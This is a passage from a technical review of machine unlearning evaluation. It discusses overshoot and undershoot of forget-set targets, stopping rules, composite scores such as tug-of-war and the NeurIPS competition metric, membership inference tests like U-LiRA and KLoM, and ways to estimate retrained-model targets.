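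An attack score that looks unusually good can also mask overshoot. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) tested AMUN, which unlearns using images altered to fool the model. When 1 per cent of the training images were deleted from a CIFAR-10 classifier, AMUN's accuracy on the forget set was 87.85 per cent, against 94.22 per cent for the retrained model. The paper scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random forgotten image as a likelier training example than a random unseen one. The AUC was 60.11 per cent for the original model, 49.98 per cent for the retrained one and 44.17 per cent for AMUN.

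A score below 50 does not mean better privacy, because an attacker who knew that AMUN overshoots could reverse the ranking and score 55.83. When 10 per cent of the images were deleted, AMUN's accuracy on the forget set was within half a point of the retrained model's, so the same method can overshoot on one request and not on another.

### Undershoot and overshoot in the same run

The most detailed evidence on individual points comes from Hayes and colleagues. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each one unlearn 40 different forget sets of 200 images from a single class. They discarded runs that failed the unlearning method's own success criteria. For SCRUB, a successful run had high accuracy on the retain set and lower accuracy on the forget set, close to its accuracy on held-out images of the same class.

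A conventional attack, which applies one rule to every image, was over 78 per cent accurate before unlearning. Its accuracy fell below 55 per cent against the two best methods, SCRUB and one that pushes many weights towards zero. Hayes and colleagues then used U-LiRA, an attack with a separate rule for each image. Against those two methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the conventional attack. Every method they tested also left some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning.

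The repair steps also reduced privacy for people who had not asked for any change. After NegGrad+, the attack worked better than before on nearly 70 per cent of the retained images, perhaps because the extra training fitted the model more closely to them.

The clearest example of points moving at different speeds comes from an experiment on a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 of their own, including 100 random strings and 100 items containing private details. The model memorised all 300. The researchers then tried to remove each group by training the model for ten more passes on the retained data.

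By the second pass, the losses on the random strings overlapped heavily with those of models that had never seen them, and the attack became much less accurate. From the third pass it improved again, and by the tenth it was as accurate as before unlearning, because losses that had started too low were now too high. The losses on the private details changed much more slowly, and after ten passes the attack on them was still nearly 80 per cent accurate. Stopping after two passes would have worked for the random strings but left the private details almost untouched.

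Chance also affects the result for a given point. Hayes and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 image on 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their training batches. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability of over 90 per cent that the image had been unlearned rather than never seen, but it was wrong for ten of the models. A stopping time that works for a point in one run may therefore fail in another.

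They also tried stopping separately for each point. Before running gradient ascent on the random strings, they measured the average log probability that each string received from models never trained on it. Once a string's log probability fell to that level, they excluded it from further steps, and they ended the run when they had excluded more than half the strings. The log probability of many excluded strings kept falling, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. The attack was still over 75 per cent accurate at the end.

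### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop when accuracy on the forget set falls to a fixed threshold. This assumes that the developer knows how accurate a retrained model would be on that set. Test accuracy is a good guide for a random forget set, but Yu and colleagues show that a fixed threshold can be badly wrong for other sets. They repeatedly deleted 30 per cent of CIFAR-100's training images, concentrating the deletions in fewer and fewer classes. The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set was 59.11 per cent when they spread the deletions evenly, 19.30 per cent at an intermediate setting and 1.82 per cent at the most concentrated one. SalUn, the variant of random labelling that edits only selected weights, scored slightly below the retrained model with evenly spread deletions (56.93 per cent) and slightly above it with the most concentrated ones (4.79 per cent).

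With a single forget point, any threshold means unlearning continues until the predicted label flips, which overshoots whenever a model retrained without that point would still label it correctly.

A second rule is to stop when test accuracy has fallen by a set amount, called a utility budget. This limits the harm to other users, but the budget does not depend on the target for the forget point. A budget that let test error rise by 2 per cent would not have stopped NegGrad+ from overshooting in Polat and colleagues' crystal experiment. A budget can also stop unlearning too soon. In Dolgova and Stich's couch experiment, gradient ascent had already lowered test accuracy while the model still recognised too many of the deleted couches.

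The third rule is SCRUB's rewinding, which Kurmanji and colleagues added for privacy requests. It replaces the missing target with a reference from held-out data:

1. Collect held-out examples with the same distribution as the forget set. If every forget point is a dog, use only dogs.
2. Run SCRUB to the end, saving a copy of the model after each pass.
3. Measure the final model's error on the held-out examples.
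4. Go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The reasoning is that by the end SCRUB has forgotten as much as it can, so any held-out examples the model still gets right must reflect what it learned from the retain set. In the experiment with 100 deleted images, rewinding reduced the attack's accuracy from 78.00 to 58.67 per cent, much closer to the 54.00 per cent for retraining. Rewinding matters most when the forget set is a small part of a class, because the model then still recognises most held-out examples of that class. The reference error is therefore low, and SCRUB is more likely to have raised the forget-set error above it.

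Rewinding assumes that the held-out examples resemble the forget set, which is hard to arrange if the deleted images are outliers or all come from one person. It also assumes that the final model's error on the held-out examples is about the same as a retrained model's. If SCRUB has raised the error on other dog images while raising it on the deleted ones, the final error is too high and the rule rewinds too little.

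With a single forget point, the rule can't choose between saved copies that still label it correctly. Suppose the error on held-out dogs is 10 per cent. The error on one dog photograph is either 0 or 100 per cent, so all the copies that label it correctly are equally close to the reference. Comparing losses instead would single out a copy, but the target would be the average loss for dogs, which is not the right loss for this dog.

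An unlearned model can match a retrained one on average over a large forget set while differing from it on individual points. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that SalUn had a tug-of-war score of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, close to the perfect score of 1. For individual images, they then compared the distribution of outputs over many unlearning runs with the distribution over many retraining runs. The average gap was 0.90 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An attack designed for unlearned models was 92.38 per cent accurate. Plain fine-tuning had a worse tug-of-war score of 0.90 but a much smaller average gap of 0.34.

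### The same update for every point

In *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that any method that treats all forget points alike will leave strongly memorised points short of their targets and push weakly memorised ones too far. They define how strongly a point is memorised as how much the weights would change if it were removed, and approximate this by the size of the point's loss gradient. By this definition, points near a decision boundary are strongly memorised, and points the model labels confidently are weakly memorised.

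A uniform update averages the gradients of the whole forget set, so the boundary points dominate it. Their predictions still change too little, because the average direction does not fit every point and the developer has to keep the steps small to protect the retain set. The confident points have almost no gradient, but the update still affects them. If it is large enough to move them out of the flat, low-loss region, their loss rises sharply.

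Li, Li and colleagues present this as a theorem, but the proof is a heuristic argument with no bound on either error. Their measure of memorisation is also doubtful. A network can fit a mislabelled photograph with near certainty, which gives the photograph a tiny gradient, so by their measure it would count as weakly memorised despite a memorisation score close to 1. The conclusion is more convincing if the memorisation score replaces the gradient, because points with different scores need different shifts, and an equal push will move some too far and others not far enough.

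Their experiments support only part of the claim. Their method, GSUO, gives confident and boundary points different targets, and on CIFAR-10 it brought accuracy on the forget set to 82.25 per cent, close to the retrained model's 81.24. With one kind of target for every point, accuracy was 95.62 or 98.80 per cent, depending on the kind. Both figures are far above the retrained model's, so a single target forgot too little on average, but they don't show that it pushed any points too far. GSUO's accuracy on the forget set was within 0.17 points of its test accuracy, but U-LiRA still had an AUC of 0.749, where guessing would give 0.5.

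### Aiming for the behaviour of unseen data

Mirlach and colleagues object to unlearning by making predictions worse. They argue that raising the loss or assigning random labels produces a symptom of forgetting, whereas the aim is for the model to treat forgotten examples as it treats examples it has never seen. They therefore propose building that aim into the training objective.

Their method, ReGUn, needs labelled data that the model never trained on. For each batch of forget points, it draws a batch of this data with the same mix of classes and averages the original model's predictions on it. It then trains the model to give this average prediction on every forget point in the batch, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. Unlike SCRUB's third term, this objective has a minimum, so it does not reward ever-larger changes.

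But the minimum is often in the wrong place. If a batch contains equal numbers of ten classes, the average prediction gives each label a probability of about 10 per cent, and ReGUn moves the model's prediction for every photograph towards that average. A retrained model would be confident about most of them. The result still depends on how strongly training on the retain set counteracts this and on when the developer stops. With a single forget point, the target is more sensible because it comes only from held-out examples of the same class.

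When Mirlach and colleagues deleted 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, ReGUn came closest to retraining on the average of four measures. Accuracy on the forget set was 95.33 per cent, about a point above retraining, and the attack's AUC was 48.90. However, test accuracy was 90.93 per cent, more than three points below the retrained model's 94.34 per cent. Correctly removing roughly 450 images would reduce test accuracy by far less.

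Yu and colleagues use held-out data to control how hard the method pushes each point. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of the true-label probability over held-out examples of the same class, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which a forget point lies above that mean. In its basic form, the weight on the point's forgetting loss is

w = 1 + tanh(z)

The weight is close to 2 for a point far above the mean and close to 0 for one far below it. It is 1 at the mean, 0.24 one standard deviation below, and 0.04 two standard deviations below. The method therefore keeps pushing a point that already looks like a typical unseen example. A class average is also a poor target for an unusually easy or difficult photograph. In their most concentrated deletion, Yu and colleagues matched the retrained model's overall accuracy on the forget set to within 1.14 points, but accuracy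 on the classes with the fewest deleted images was 13.04 points too low.

Xiao and colleagues replace the class average with a separate target for each point. Their method, SALA, estimates the mean and spread of the log-odds scores that retrained models would give the point, and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the point's score and that mean. The penalty pulls a point back if it overshoots, which leaving the point out of further steps cannot do. Unlearning stops when a chosen share of the points, such as 95 per cent, lie within a set distance of their targets.

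Adding SALA to SalUn on CIFAR-10 reduced the average gap per image from 0.90 to 0.14 and the attack's accuracy from 92.38 to 52.15 per cent. Test accuracy was 94.44 per cent, slightly above the retrained model's 93.84. Estimating the targets took 64 extra training runs, though the developer can reuse them for later requests. An estimate from a single specially arranged training run left the gap at 0.25 and the attack's accuracy at 55.97 per cent. The stopping rule still allows one point in twenty to miss its target, and this could be a point whose owner asked for its removal.

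## Combining the two measurements into one verdict

Anyone choosing between two unlearning methods, or between two stopping points for the same method, has to weigh forgetting against accuracy. Researchers usually do this with a formula that combines the measurements into a single score. Which option scores higher can depend on the formula. Suppose two methods, A and B, are each applied to the same model to remove a random forget set, and a retrained model is available for comparison.

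| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Method B | 0.05 | 0.985 | 0.90 |
| Unedited original | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.935 |

Method A comes close to the retrained model on all three kinds of data. Method B mislabels nearly the whole forget set, while the retrained model still labels most of it correctly because it learned from similar examples.

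### Scores that need no retrained model

The simplest score is test accuracy minus accuracy on the forget set. Method B scores 0.85 and method A scores 0.01. The retrained model also scores 0.01, so by this rule B is far better than correct removal.

Another option is the harmonic mean. If u is 1 minus the accuracy on the forget set and t is test accuracy, it equals

2ut / (u + t)

This score is close to zero whenever u or t is, so a model can't score well by forgetting nothing or by losing all its accuracy. Method B scores 0.92, method A 0.18, the retrained model 0.15 and the unedited model 0. A different average does not solve the problem, because every correct label on the forget set still counts as a failure in u.

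Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe a similar measure, the Adaptive Unlearning Score, which combines accuracy on the forget set with the test accuracy lost during unlearning. They also point out that some researchers aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, regardless of how accurate a retrained model would be on it. Scores like these suit that aim, but they are misleading when the aim is to remove the data's influence.

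Test data can partly stand in for the missing retrained model. Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, build a membership inference attack into the unlearning itself. A classifier tries to distinguish the model's outputs on the forget set from its outputs on test data, and their method minimises

(loss on the retain set) + α × (the classifier's success)

where α sets how much performance the developer will give up to make the forget set harder to detect.

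Even a crude version of this check flags method B. Suppose the classifier uses only whether each label is right, and assigns an example to the forget set when the label is wrong. With equal numbers of forget and test examples, it would be correct 92.5 per cent of the time for B and 50.5 per cent for A, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. For the unedited model, assigning an example to the forget set when the label is right works better, but is correct only 53 per cent of the time. Losses or full lists of probabilities give the classifier more information.

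### Scores that need a retrained model

Other scores use the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies, ignoring which is higher. Let g_F, g_R and g_T be the gaps on the forget set, retain set and test data. Two common scores are

average gap = (g_F + g_R + g_T) / 3

tug-of-war = (1 − g_F) × (1 − g_R) × (1 − g_T)

Zhao and colleagues introduced the tug-of-war score. A perfect match gives an average gap of 0 and a tug-of-war score of 1.

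| Model | Test minus forget | Harmonic mean | Average gap | Tug-of-war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 0.95 |
| Method B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.302 | 0.13 |
| Unedited original | −0.065 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.91 |

Both comparisons with the retrained model rank A first and B last. But they also rank the unedited model close behind A, even though it has unlearned nothing.

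When all the gaps are small, the tug-of-war score is roughly 1 minus three times the average gap, so ranking models by either score gives almost the same order. The two scores differ more when one gap is large. Gaps of 0.6, 0 and 0 have the same average as three gaps of 0.2, but the tug-of-war scores are 0.40 and 0.51.

With a single forget point and one retrained model, g_F can only be 0 or 1. If only one of the unlearned and retrained models labels the point correctly, the tug-of-war score is 0, however well the models agree elsewhere. If both are right, the forget point has no effect on the score. The unedited model therefore scores close to 1 whenever the retrained model still labels the forget point correctly.

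Many researchers add a fourth gap to the average, for the result of a membership inference attack, which can change the ranking. *LoReUn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for ten existing methods used to remove a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. Boundary expanding, which gives the forget set new labels, had an average gap of 1.43 percentage points, against 3.79 for fine-tuning on the retain set. But its tug-of-war score was slightly worse, at 94.4 out of 100 against 94.9. Both methods left accuracy on the forget set nearly five points too high. Boundary expanding had the smaller average gap because its attack result almost equalled the retrained model's, while fine-tuning's was ten points off.

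### Avoiding a single number

Any single score sets how much forgetting makes up for a given loss of accuracy. A Pareto front avoids this by keeping every model that no other model beats on one measurement without doing worse on another. If lower accuracy on the forget set and higher test accuracy count as better, the front eliminates none of the four models in the example. If smaller gaps from the retrained model on the forget set and test data count as better, method B drops out because A is closer on both. The unedited model stays because its test accuracy is closer to the retrained model's than A's is.

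Another approach is to compare methods at matched retention, meaning the same level of preserved performance. Most methods have a setting, such as the number of steps, that controls how strongly they edit the model. The evaluator adjusts this setting until every method has the same test accuracy, then compares how much each has forgotten. This prevents a method from looking better only because it ran for longer. In their entanglement experiment, Wybitul and colleagues instead compared the damage at equal amounts of forgetting.

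Two methods can be compared at equal test accuracy without a retrained model, but judging how well they forget still requires a target for accuracy on the forget set. Suppose method A and a gentler run of method B both have a test accuracy of 0.91, but A's accuracy on the forget set is 0.90 and B's is 0.60. An evaluator who wants the lowest forget-set accuracy would choose B. If the evaluator knew that the retrained model scores 0.92 on the forget set, they would choose A because its accuracy is closer to that.

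### The NeurIPS competition

In 2023, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, ran a competition on unlearning that attracted 1,121 teams. The original model predicted a person's age group from a photograph of their face. The forget set held about 2 per cent of the training images and included every training image of the people in it. Entrants could not see the data or the details of the tests, and their methods had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

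The organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, scored each entry by

Q × (retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy)

where Q measures the quality of forgetting. They calculated Q by comparing whole distributions of models, one forget point at a time:

1. Produce many unlearned models and an equal number of retrained ones. The competition used 512 of each.
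2. For one forget point, record the log-odds score that each model gives the true label.
3. Try many simple attacks that guess from this score whether a model is unlearned or retrained. Some use one threshold. Others use two, which helps when the scores of one group are more tightly clustered.
4. For each attack, let a be the share of unlearned models it mistakes for retrained ones and b the share of retrained models it mistakes for unlearned ones. Calculate

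   ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − a)/b), ln((1 − δ − b)/a) }

   and keep the largest ε from any attack.
5. Give the point a score of 1 if ε is below 0.5, and halve the score for each further step of 0.5.
6. Average the scores over the forget set to get Q.

This ε estimates the one in the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning, but only for the model's output on that point. With δ set to zero, if the best attack is wrong 45 per cent of the time on both kinds of model, ε is 0.20 and the point scores 1. If it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, ε is 0.85 and the score is a half. At 10 per cent, ε is 2.20 and the score is a sixteenth. Q therefore penalises both overshoot and undershoot.

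The accuracy part of the formula has less effect. In the worked example, it would multiply Q by 0.969 for method A and 0.963 for method B, so almost all the difference between them would have to come from Q. For the unedited model the factor would be 1.01, because it rises slightly above 1 when a model is more accurate than the retrained one.

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues tested seven of the top eight entries more thoroughly. Sebastian had the best forgetting score, but its score fell the most when they took accuracy into account. It resets the 99 per cent of weights closest to zero in the main layers, then trains the model again on the retain set. SCRUB kept high accuracy on retained and test data but scored poorly on forgetting. Two other entries, Kookmin and Seif, had high retain accuracy but low test accuracy, so the choice of accuracy measure affects which methods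 look good.

Several entries beat the best existing methods on both forgetting and the final score, but their designers had developed them to maximise that score. The organisers tried to make the comparison fairer by tuning the existing methods on it too. They then tested all the methods on handwritten characters with little further tuning. Sebastian was still one of the strongest, but random labelling, a much older method, outperformed some of the top entries.

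The accuracy gap on the forget set also gives little information, since methods with similar gaps often had very different values of Q.

Test accuracy would have been a poor substitute for the missing target here. The retrained model labelled 85.6 per cent of the forget set correctly, while the original model's test accuracy was 96.4 per cent. The forget set contained only two of the ten age groups. The retrained model had not trained on any photographs of the people in it, whereas the test data probably included other photographs of people in the training set. A check like Di and colleagues' could therefore detect a difference between forget and test data even after perfect removal.

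This kind of evaluation takes a lot of compute. For the most rigorous version, Triantafillou and colleagues repeated the calculation 20 times, each time with 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained ones, for a total of 20,480 of each. Reusing models across the repeats gave similar scores and the same ranking. The version that took the least compute, which the competition used, started every unlearning run from one original model and underestimated one of the top entries.

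### The unedited model as a control

Comparing an unlearned model with the unedited original can show that a good score required no unlearning. When the forget set is random, the unedited model's accuracy usually differs much from the retrained model's only on the forget set, and even that gap may be just a few points. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Li, Shen and colleagues, the retrained model labelled 94.51 per cent of the forget set correctly. An unedited model that labelled every training image correctly and matched the retrained model's test accuracy would have a tug-of-war score of about 94.5. Four of the ten existing methods scored lower than that, and two more beat it by less than half a point.

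The control, which is the unedited model, does much worse when the forget set is an entire class. The retrained model then gets every deleted image wrong, so the control's score is close to zero. The ten methods scored between 28.4 and 99.1 in this test, compared with 93.4 to 99.1 for random deletion. Fine-tuning scored 33.5, down from 94.9 for random deletion.

Wichert and Sikdar (2024), in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, found that Knowledge Gap Alignment, an unlearning method for language processing, passed the usual test while doing almost nothing. The method is meant to make a model treat the forget set like unseen data. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify contract clauses, then used the method to remove 100 random examples. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's examples that the model finds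 with how often it is right when it uses that label.

| Model | F1 on forget set | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.27 | 94.79 |
| Unlearned | 94.69 | 94.88 |
| Original | 93.81 | 94.84 |

The original and unlearned models both have scores close to the retrained model's. The cosine similarity between the original and unlearned weights was at least 0.999999 in every layer. Unlearning also moved the model's predictions on the forget set further from the retrained model's, raising the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.0058 to 0.0235.

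The dataset was part of the problem. Wichert and Sikdar could remove up to 90 per cent of the contract data and retrain without significantly affecting performance, so deleting 100 examples from it is a poor test of whether a method works.

### Choosing a harder forget set

The unedited model's score depends heavily on how strongly it memorised the forget set. Zhao and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with forget sets of 3,000 images.

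| Model | Low memorisation | Medium memorisation | High memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited original | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| Random labelling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |

All the tested methods beat the unedited model on the most memorised images, but none beat it on the least memorised ones, although SCRUB equalled it. A benchmark of only highly memorised images would favour SalUn and random labelling and would not show how badly they overshoot on ordinary images.

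The tug-of-war score also gives the forget set as much weight as the much larger retain set. Zhao and colleagues also counted how often each model's predicted label differed from the retrained model's. With the highly memorised forget set, the unedited model differed 7.3 per cent of the time and random labelling 12.9 per cent, even though random labelling had the better tug-of-war score. The order presumably reversed because the count covered many images outside the forget set, where random labelling did damage.

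Wichert and Sikdar instead used influence functions on three other text datasets to find the training examples that affect the model most. One of the datasets, SST2, consists of sentences from film reviews. When they removed 1 to 5 per cent of its examples at random, the unlearned model stayed close to the retrained one. But when they removed the most influential examples and trained only the model's final layers, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set was well above the retrained model's. Training the whole network gave less consistent results, and the differences also varied between datasets.

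The original model's accuracy was only 10.1 per cent on the most influential hundredth of SST2, compared with 92.3 per cent on a random hundredth. A score that rewards low accuracy on the forget set would therefore rate the original model highly on the influential examples, before any unlearning. Wichert and Sikdar recommend testing on both random and influential examples.

In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the forget set that is hardest to unlearn. Their algorithm starts with a selection of training examples and repeats two steps. It first trains a network to fit the other data while raising the loss on the selected examples. It then changes the selection to favour examples whose loss is still low. The final set contains images that the network keeps recognising even when it is trained to forget them.

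They call this the worst case, but when they selected a tenth of CIFAR-10 in this way, a model retrained without those images still labelled all of them correctly, compared with 94.72 per cent of a random forget set. The target shift must be small for most of these images, so a method that barely changes the model should do very well.

The next table gives the average gap in percentage points, including a membership inference attack. CF-k continues training only the last few layers on the retain set.

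| Method | Random forget set | "Worst-case" forget set |
|---|---|---|
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Random labelling | 4.38 | 24.88 |

CF-k ranked sixth of nine methods on the random set but first on the other set, and SalUn fell from first to sixth. On the random set, CF-k mislabelled only 0.02 per cent of the images it was meant to forget, while the retrained model mislabelled 5.28 per cent, so CF-k hardly forgot anything. Its good result on the other set shows that those images needed little change.

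Almost all of SalUn's large gap comes from the attack, which classed 96.43 per cent of the forgotten images as unseen for SalUn but none for the retrained model. SalUn still labelled 99 per cent of the forgotten images correctly, and its three accuracies give a tug-of-war score of 0.98, so an evaluator who used only accuracy would have missed the problem. Fan and colleagues conclude that relabelling methods give a false sense of effectiveness on such images.

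Researchers also disagree about what makes an example hard to forget. Li, Shen and colleagues count an example as forgotten when the model starts to label it wrongly, so the examples with the lowest loss seem hardest to forget. They therefore give these examples more weight during unlearning. Zhao and colleagues aim to match retraining, so they consider an example easy to forget if the retrained model would still label it correctly.

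One experiment tested whether it helps to treat easy and hard examples differently, using a forget set with 1,000 images from each of three levels of memorisation. Applying SalUn to all 3,000 at once gave a tug-of-war score of 0.731. The best procedure scored 0.965. It left the model unchanged for the least memorised images, used fine-tuning for the middle group and applied SalUn only to the most memorised.

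## Finding the right target without retraining the whole model

The most reliable way to learn what a model should predict on a forget point is to train many models without that point and look at the spread of their outputs. The two strictest tests of unlearning methods, U-LiRA and KLoM, depend on large collections of trained models. This is practical for researchers working with small image classifiers, but usually not for a developer with one deletion request and a large model. Several methods estimate the target with less computation.

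### Two tests built on many trained models

U-LiRA measures how well an attacker can distinguish images that a model has unlearned from images it never saw. Georgiev and colleagues set out the version that researchers run in practice:

1. Train a number of original models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each model, draw many random forget sets from its half and unlearn each one separately, starting from the same original.
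3. Set some of the unlearned models aside as targets and keep the rest for reference.
4. For a given image, find the reference models that unlearned it and those that never trained on it. Fit a normal distribution to the outputs of each group.
5. Take a target model's output on the image and guess that the model belongs to whichever group makes this output more likely.
6. Average the accuracy of these guesses over all the target models, using equal numbers of unlearned and never-seen images. After perfect unlearning it would be 50 per cent.

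Each model trains on half the data, so about half of the models have never seen any given image, and nobody has to retrain for each forget set. The original U-LiRA experiments still needed 10,240 unlearning runs, and Georgiev and colleagues used 50 original models and 2,000 unlearning runs.

They also introduced KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins, which compares unlearned models with retrained ones directly:

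1. Train 100 models on the retain set.
2. Train another 100 on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each.
3. For a given image, record the margin in all 200 models. This version of the margin isn't limited to values between −1 and 1.
4. Sort the margins into 20 bins. If p is the share of retrained models in a bin and q the share of unlearned ones, the score is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the bins.

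A score of zero means the two groups have the same distribution of margins. Empty bins count as 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12. If 70 of the retrained models fall in one bin and 30 in the next, the score is 0.08 when the unlearned models split evenly between these bins and about 7.4 when they all fall in the second.

A method that ruins the model can pass U-LiRA but not KLoM. Suppose unlearning leaves every model with a margin of 7 on every image. A target model then gives the same output on images it unlearned and images it never saw, so the attack makes the same guess for both. That guess is right for half of the images, so the attack's accuracy is 50 per cent, the score for perfect unlearning. A model that guesses at random also behaves the same way on both kinds of image. KLoM gives both models a poor score because their outputs differ from those of retrained models.

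Georgiev and colleagues ran gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 with steps that were too large, which brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50 per cent but also lowered the model's accuracy on held-out images by 20 per cent. A U-LiRA result therefore means little without test accuracy beside it. KLoM can be calculated for forgotten, retained and unseen images, and zero is the best score on all of them, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much forgetting is worth a given loss of accuracy.

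KLoM can also evaluate a method on one particular forget set, including a set of closely related images, whereas U-LiRA uses random forget sets. But the 100 retrained models are useful only for that forget set. KLoM's result also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins, while U-LiRA's depends on the outputs being roughly normally distributed.

### Predicting the retrained outputs

Datamodel Matching replaces retraining with a prediction of its result. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's output on one input from the list of examples in its training data. Georgiev and colleagues use a linear one, in which each training example i has a coefficient β_i(x) for its effect on the output for x. The predicted output is a constant plus the coefficients of all the examples present, so deleting the forget set F subtracts its coefficients:

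target for x = original output on x − Σ β_i(x), summed over the examples i in F

Suppose the original model gives the true label of a deleted photograph a score of 5. The photograph's own coefficient is 1.7, and a similar photograph in the forget set has a coefficient of 0.3. The target score is 3.0 if the developer deletes both photographs and 3.3 if the developer deletes only the first.

The full method has four steps:

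1. Train many models on random halves of the data and record their outputs.
2. For each input and label, fit the coefficients by regression, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero.
3. Calculate targets for every forget point and for a sample of retained points.
4. Fine-tune the original model to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and these targets.

The last step has a definite end point, which avoids the missing-targets problem. This step must include the forget points. Georgiev and colleagues showed why by deleting five points from a ridge regression on 100 points with 400 features. Less than 0.01 per cent of the correct change to the weights lay in directions that affect predictions on the retained points, so matching the correct outputs on those points alone made almost no progress.

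On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried three random forget sets and six made up of related images, such as dogs facing the same way. When they used the outputs of retrained models as targets, fine-tuning achieved KLoM scores close to those of full retraining with less than 5 per cent of the compute. Targets from datamodels worked nearly as well.

The method also avoided most of the usual loss of accuracy. The researchers chose each method's settings for the best KLoM score on the forget set, then measured the model's overall accuracy. After unlearning one forget set, SCRUB's accuracy was 81.6 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent after retraining. After unlearning another, gradient ascent's was 10.9 per cent, about what guessing would give. Datamodel Matching stayed between 89.5 and 89.9 per cent for all nine sets. This was 0.9 to 1.5 points above the retrained models, so it did not match retraining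 exactly. It differed most on some of the retained images, perhaps because the fine-tuning undid part of the original model's overfitting to them.

For random forget sets, a simpler formula that used only each point's own coefficient did equally well. This coefficient measures much the same thing as the memorisation score. The simpler formula was not enough for sets of related images, because similar examples support one another's predictions. A single forget point's own coefficient is enough to set its target, but predicting what should happen to its neighbours requires the coefficients that link them to it.

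Most of the computation is in the first step. The main experiments used 20,000 models, each trained on half the data. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, that equals about 10,000 full training runs. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which still equals about 500 full runs. They leave this training out of their compute comparison because a developer does it once and can reuse the coefficients. But a developer who expects fewer than about 500 unlearning requests would use less compute by retraining for each one.

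TRAK, a faster way of estimating the coefficients, needed about a thousandth of the compute of the 20,000-model version, or roughly ten full training runs. It matched retraining less closely than that version did, but more closely than the earlier methods. Both versions have only been tried on one request at a time, and after many edits the model might drift so far that the stored coefficients no longer apply.

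### A small model trained on the neighbours

Local Teacher Distillation, which Dolgova and Stich proposed as a replacement for random labels, gets its targets from a single small model. It needs the original model, the forget set and the retain set:

1. Calculate the original model's representation of every training example and average those of the forget set.
2. Select the k retained examples whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to that average.
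3. Train a small network, the teacher, on these neighbours with their true labels.
4. Run the teacher on the forget set. Keep its three highest probabilities for each example and rescale them to add up to 1.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the retain set with true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities.

The teacher was not trained on the forget set, so its predictions there reflect nearby retained examples. To choose k without a retrained model, Dolgova and Stich take one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the original model and check how far from the forget set the drop in retained accuracy extends. The most affected images indicate how large the neighbourhood should be.

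The experiment tested the method by deleting half the couch images in CIFAR-100. The original network had 56 layers and the teacher had eight. The table compares teachers trained on different retained images, with accuracies in per cent.

| Teacher's training images | Teacher on deleted couches | Unlearned model on deleted couches | Unlearned model on test couches | Unlearned model on all test images |
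|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the forget set | 47.9 | 53.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |
| Random | 0.3 | 20.0 | 37.6 | 70.5 |
| Farthest from the forget set | 0.0 | 15.9 | 37.8 | 70.6 |
| Full retraining, for comparison | – | 47.4 | 49.6 | 72.1 |

The teacher trained on neighbours recognised almost the same share of the deleted couches as a fully retrained model. The teacher trained on a random selection had few couches in its training data, so it rarely predicted that label, and the unlearned model forgot far too much. Overall test accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases, so it did not reveal that two of the teachers had supplied bad targets.

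With the right neighbours, the unlearned model labelled 97.4 per cent of the retained couches correctly, about two points below retraining. The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

Accuracy on test couches is still 6.6 points below retraining. The teacher's average is nearly perfect, but its predictions for individual couches may still be wrong, and they depend on how many neighbours it trains on and for how long. Dolgova and Stich chose a forget set of similar images, so one average representation makes sense. They suggest using several teachers or clusters for more varied sets. A single forget point avoids this problem because its own representation replaces the average, but they did not test that case.

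### A reference from unseen examples of the same class

FaLW (Yu and colleagues) compares each forget point with held-out examples of its class and needs no extra training run. Its basic weight is 1 + tanh(z), where z is the number of standard deviations between the point's probability and the class mean.

The full version reacts more strongly in classes with few deleted examples, where errors tend to be larger. It calculates

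B = (N / (C × N_c))^τ

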